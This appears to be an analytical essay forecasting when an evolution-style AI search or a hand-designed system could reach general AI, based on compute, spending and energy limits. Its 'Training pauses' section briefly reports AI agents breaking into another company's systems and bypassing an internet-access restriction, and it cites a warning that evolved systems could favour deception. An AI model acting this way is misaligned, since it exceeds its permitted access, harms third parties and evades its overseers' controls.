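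The second factor, longer training runs, will soon stop helping. If the trend continued, the longest runs would last a year by about 2029, and Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to go beyond that. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* predicts that growth in run length will slow to 10–20% a year through 2030, because fast progress favors short development cycles. If runs stop getting longer and the computing power used for them keeps growing 3.55-fold a year, reaching 10^41 FLOP will take 26 years instead of 20.

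Fivefold annual growth could still last until 2030, which would produce a run of about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP by the middle of that year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip production would allow 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year.

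After that, the world's total supply of chips becomes the limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that supply at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s in early 2026. At 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s each, they could do 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training run grew fivefold every year, it would need every AI chip in the world for a full year by around 2033. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the supply. At 2.6-fold growth, a 10^41 FLOP run would become possible around 2054 if nobody used AI chips for anything else.

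Even that growth may not last. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023, and sees weak signs of a further slowdown. But supply seems on track to match earlier forecasts for the next year or two. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected the equivalent of 100 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2027, and 15 million growing 2.6-fold a year for two years comes to 101 million.

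### Money, buildings and energy

Spending has grown almost as fast as compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

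Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest over $1 trillion in 2027. If that amount then tripled every year, it would reach $27 trillion in 2030, nearly the annual output of the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined investment of five of these companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors.

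Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as more typical for a cluster of that size, and four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion site, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts. A company that has to commit money five years ahead must do so before it knows whether the previous model justified the spending.

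Cotra assumed limits of this kind. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that spending on a training run cannot exceed 1% of the largest economy's annual output, and that chip prices stop falling after six orders of magnitude. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and 1% of American output is $300 billion, that sum buys about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP today, and would buy 1.6 × 10^35 if prices fell by another six orders of magnitude. On these assumptions no project could ever afford 10^41 FLOP, and better algorithms would have to reduce the compute needed by the remaining six orders of magnitude.

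Energy is a harder limit. The theoretical minimum mentioned earlier for one operation on 32-bit numbers is about 10^-19 joules. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^22 joules, or about 16 times the energy that humanity uses in a year. AI now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, and even at the theoretical minimum, 100 gigawatts for a year would power only about 3 × 10^37 FLOP. Arithmetic with shorter numbers needs less energy, and reversible computing might avoid the limit, but nobody has built a large reversible computer. The 2045 date is therefore very doubtful as a forecast, though the calculation is still useful. A search based on evolution would be possible in the next few decades only with large gains in efficiency.

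### One large run or many small ones

Grok 4's training run is a natural starting point for a hand-designed system, but a search can use chips that are more spread out. Training one large network requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so developers prefer to keep them at one site. The candidates in a population can learn separately and return only their scores, so an outer loop could spread them over many data centres and run them when the chips would otherwise be idle.

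The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. It could do 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, while all the world's AI chips could do nearly 80 times as much in a year. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap between the largest site and the world total may narrow.

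No company controls all those chips. OpenAI had about a tenth of them at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had a similar number, between 1 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A tenth of the world's supply could do 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, 28 times what Grok 4's training run used. If compute grows fivefold a year, starting from this amount instead of Grok 4's makes every date about two years earlier.

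A laboratory would have to turn away customers to use all of its chips this way. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the supply of tokens from AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, and demand about tenfold. The advantage of spreading out also disappears if each candidate is as large as Grok 4, because every test is then one large run.

### Efficiency gains and simulated worlds

Better algorithms reduce the compute required, and researchers have measured gains of about threefold a year in leading AI systems. If a search improved at that rate too, it would gain another 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, and the wait for 10^41 FLOP would fall from 20 years to 12. This adjustment would count the same improvements twice unless the savings term excluded them.

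There are good reasons to doubt that the rate applies to an evolutionary search. Researchers measured it on networks that learn from pictures or text. An evolutionary search also has to simulate bodies, collisions and weather, and better methods for training networks don't reduce the compute this takes. Suppose a search takes 10^36 FLOP, half for the learners and half for their world. After ten years of threefold progress each year, the learners need 59,000 times less compute, but the world still needs 5 × 10^35 FLOP, so the total has only halved.

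Better chips may not speed up the simulation as much either. Part of their recent gain comes from using lower-precision numbers, and the 2.6-fold growth in world capacity counts 8-bit operations. Neural networks can work at low precision, but in a physical simulation the rounding errors can build up from step to step until objects drift or pass through one another. A world generated by a neural network, as in Genie 3, would benefit from better chips and better networks, but it would rely on what the network had learned from recorded video, which moves the project towards a hybrid.

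### Both routes use the same computers

Growing compute helps the hand-designed route as well. If both routes can use the same machines, the one that needs less compute becomes feasible first, whatever the growth rate. The next table applies the formula to both routes. The third column starts from Grok 4's training run and assumes fivefold growth. The fourth assumes that a project can use a tenth of the world's AI chips for a year, and that their capacity grows 2.6-fold a year from the start of 2026.

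| Route and estimate | FLOP | From the largest run | From a tenth of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, evolution's compute | 10^41 | 2045 | 2056 |
| Automated, 5 orders saved | 10^36 | 2038 | 2044 |
| Automated, genome anchor | 10^33 to 3 × 10^33 | 2034 to 2035 | 2037 to 2038 |
| Automated, 10 orders saved | 10^31 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Guided by a language model, 1,000 learners with 1,000 lifetimes each | 10^30 | 2030 | 2030 |
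| Guided by a language model, 1,000 learners with 25 lifetimes each | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2027 | 2026 |
| Hand-designed, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2036 | 2041 |
| Hand-designed, direct approach after Epoch AI's reduction | 10^32 | 2033 | 2035 |
| Hand-designed, short horizon | 10^31 to 10^32 | 2031 to 2033 | 2032 to 2035 |

The two ranges cover Cotra's medians and the slightly different ones in Epoch AI's summary of her report. The dates don't account for progress in algorithms, which would most reliably make the dates in the hand-designed rows earlier. They also leave out the compute used for experiments while developing a hand-designed system. If experiments use four times as much compute as the final run, as OpenAI's may have done in 2025, the total rises fivefold and the hand-designed dates in the third column become about a year later.

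Clune argued that AI-GAs have an advantage because they can easily use more compute as it arrives, but the table shows that this is not enough. More compute favours the automated route only if people run out of good ways to use it, for instance because nobody manages to combine dozens of building blocks into one system. That was Clune's other main argument, and his forecast depends on it. So far, people have used each increase in compute with a few general methods, such as training larger transformers on more text. Clune allowed for this possibility in 2019 when he wrote that the hand-designed route might need only a few building blocks.

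Enough compute also doesn't guarantee that the search will work. Clune thought that the same amount of compute might achieve little for years and then suddenly be enough once researchers found the last missing ingredient. The dates are the earliest at which an attempt could succeed, and a project with the wrong ingredients could still fail long after them.

### Forecasts of general AI

We can compare these dates with forecasts of when general AI will arrive by any route. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question is much stricter, because it requires one system to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

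*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The survey counts AI as general only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median forecast is an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047. These answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

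The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from a day's work to a working year's would take eight doublings, or about three years. This calculation gives the earliest of the dates for very capable AI, but it assumes that a trend measured mostly on programming tasks continues well beyond the range of the tests. It also provides little evidence about work that is hard to check.

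Clune gave a 30% chance in 2023 that general AI would arrive by 2030. He defined it as AI that does half of the work people were paid for in 2023, a lower standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

Different definitions explain part of the spread from 2028 to 2050, but people also disagree about how well success on tests carries over to real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Those models would already satisfy much of the "weakly general" definition, so the result is a reason to take the stricter questions more seriously.

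### Training pauses

Developers may also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. In September, after an agent bypassed a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any evaluation or use in which they operate tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards.

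If one company pauses while chip makers keep working, the pause delays a date in the table by less than the length of the pause, because the company returns to a larger supply of chips. A year's pause in building chips and data centres would delay every date in the table by a year. The pauses so far have been short, and Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

A long pause could affect both routes. A search that uses a language model to write and run candidate programs needs the kind of tool use that OpenAI suspended in September. An evolutionary search in a closed simulated world would be easier to continue under such a suspension. However, Clune warned in 2019 that competition in such a world could favour violence and deception, and that people would have less control over the resulting system's values than if they had built it piece by piece.

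### A search on evolution's scale

If the automated route needs 10^41 FLOP, the hand-designed route almost certainly comes first. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's median years fall before 2056, when one laboratory's share of the world's chips could supply that much compute, and every hand-designed estimate in the table falls earlier. The energy calculation suggests that a full-scale search would not be possible until much later than 2056.

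This conclusion assumes that hand-designed methods will work. The expert panel gives about a 20% chance that general AI will not exist by 2100. If researchers had spent decades failing to find the right learning algorithm, an automated search would become more attractive, but it would still have to need far less compute than evolution.

### A search with large savings

If 10 orders of magnitude are saved, the automated route needs 10^31 FLOP, which a leading laboratory might have in 2031 or 2032. That is close to Metaculus's date for the first general AI system and almost twenty years before the expert panel's median. Cotra's short-horizon estimate for a hand-designed network is 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP.

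Someone who accepts both the savings and the panel's median should therefore expect the automated route to succeed first. But the date holds only if researchers already know in 2031 which savings are safe. They would need a simplified world, a population size and a selection rule that together do as well as evolution with ten billion times less compute, and they would have to succeed on the first attempt. If nine full-sized searches failed before the tenth succeeded, the total compute would rise tenfold and the date would move to 2033. If failures raised the total a millionfold, the date would move to 2040.

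The hand-designed route also has the advantage that developers can sell the systems they build along the way. Revenue from chatbots and coding agents already funds part of the next training run. A population of simulated animals earns nothing until it produces something useful, so investors would have to fund it for years based only on an idea. Unless progress in hand-designed systems stalls, they look more likely to reach general intelligence first, even if the savings are real.

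### A search guided by a language model

A language model that proposes good candidates could reduce the requirement to 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP. A leading laboratory could already reach the lower figure, and might reach the higher one by 2030. Compute would then hardly delay the search. Success would depend on whether the model can propose a learning algorithm better than any people have described, and whether tests of practical length can detect the improvement.

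If both conditions hold, a hybrid will probably arrive before a purely hand-designed system or a search that starts from nothing. The laboratories with the best language models also have the most chips, and they can add a hybrid search to their existing experiments at little risk. The evidence for the first condition is still poor, both from the tests by Kirgis and colleagues and from the search by Sygkounas and colleagues. If the models don't get better at having ideas, people will keep choosing the main direction and hand-designed methods will succeed first.

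In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, Clune still argued that AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) may be the fastest path to general intelligence, but said that pretraining would probably be an essential ingredient. In 2023 he suggested that using a GPT-like model inside an AI-GA could bring success decades sooner. He agreed that nobody could afford an architecture search in which every candidate was a full GPT training run, and proposed testing ideas at small scale and scaling up only a few.

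Clune has since co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build AI that improves itself. His *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* treats self-improving AI and AI-generating algorithms as the same thing and calls their creation inevitable. In a post announcing the company, he repeated that the approach from his 2019 paper "will likely be the fastest path". He hasn't withdrawn his forecast, but it now covers much more, because a self-improving system can start from a model that people designed and trained on human text, whereas the AI-generating algorithm of 2019 was supposed to learn nearly everything. If such a hybrid succeeded first, it would support his current forecast but only partly support the original one.

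The company's budget also shows how much it depends on reducing the compute needed. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that the company had published no concrete technical results when it announced its funding. At $2 an hour for an H100, the full $650 million would buy about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is less than Grok 4's training run used, and enough for only 350 human lifetimes of learning. The money might pay for many small experiments with language models as designers, but not for anything resembling evolution.

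### The view that nobody will need evolution's compute

Byrnes rejects the comparison with evolution in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the human genome to the code that engineers write for a learning program, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. The engineers take the place of evolution. If he is right, the only compute relevant to the date is what the engineers use for their experiments and the final run, not 10^41 FLOP.

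Some people who use Cotra's report reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They treat the evolution anchor as a loose upper limit on the compute that could be needed, and they expect general AI to arrive long before anyone gets near it. They therefore think that adding a few orders of magnitude for the simulated environment or for luck hardly changes the forecast. The addition would matter much more to someone who expected to reach general AI by extending the compute trend all the way to 10^41 FLOP.

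Byrnes makes a strong case against literally rerunning evolution, supported by both the growth of the chip supply and the energy calculation. His prediction that people will write the learning algorithm is weaker. AI systems now write much of the code at the laboratories, and if one of them eventually writes the decisive algorithm, that prediction will be wrong even though no one needed evolution's compute.
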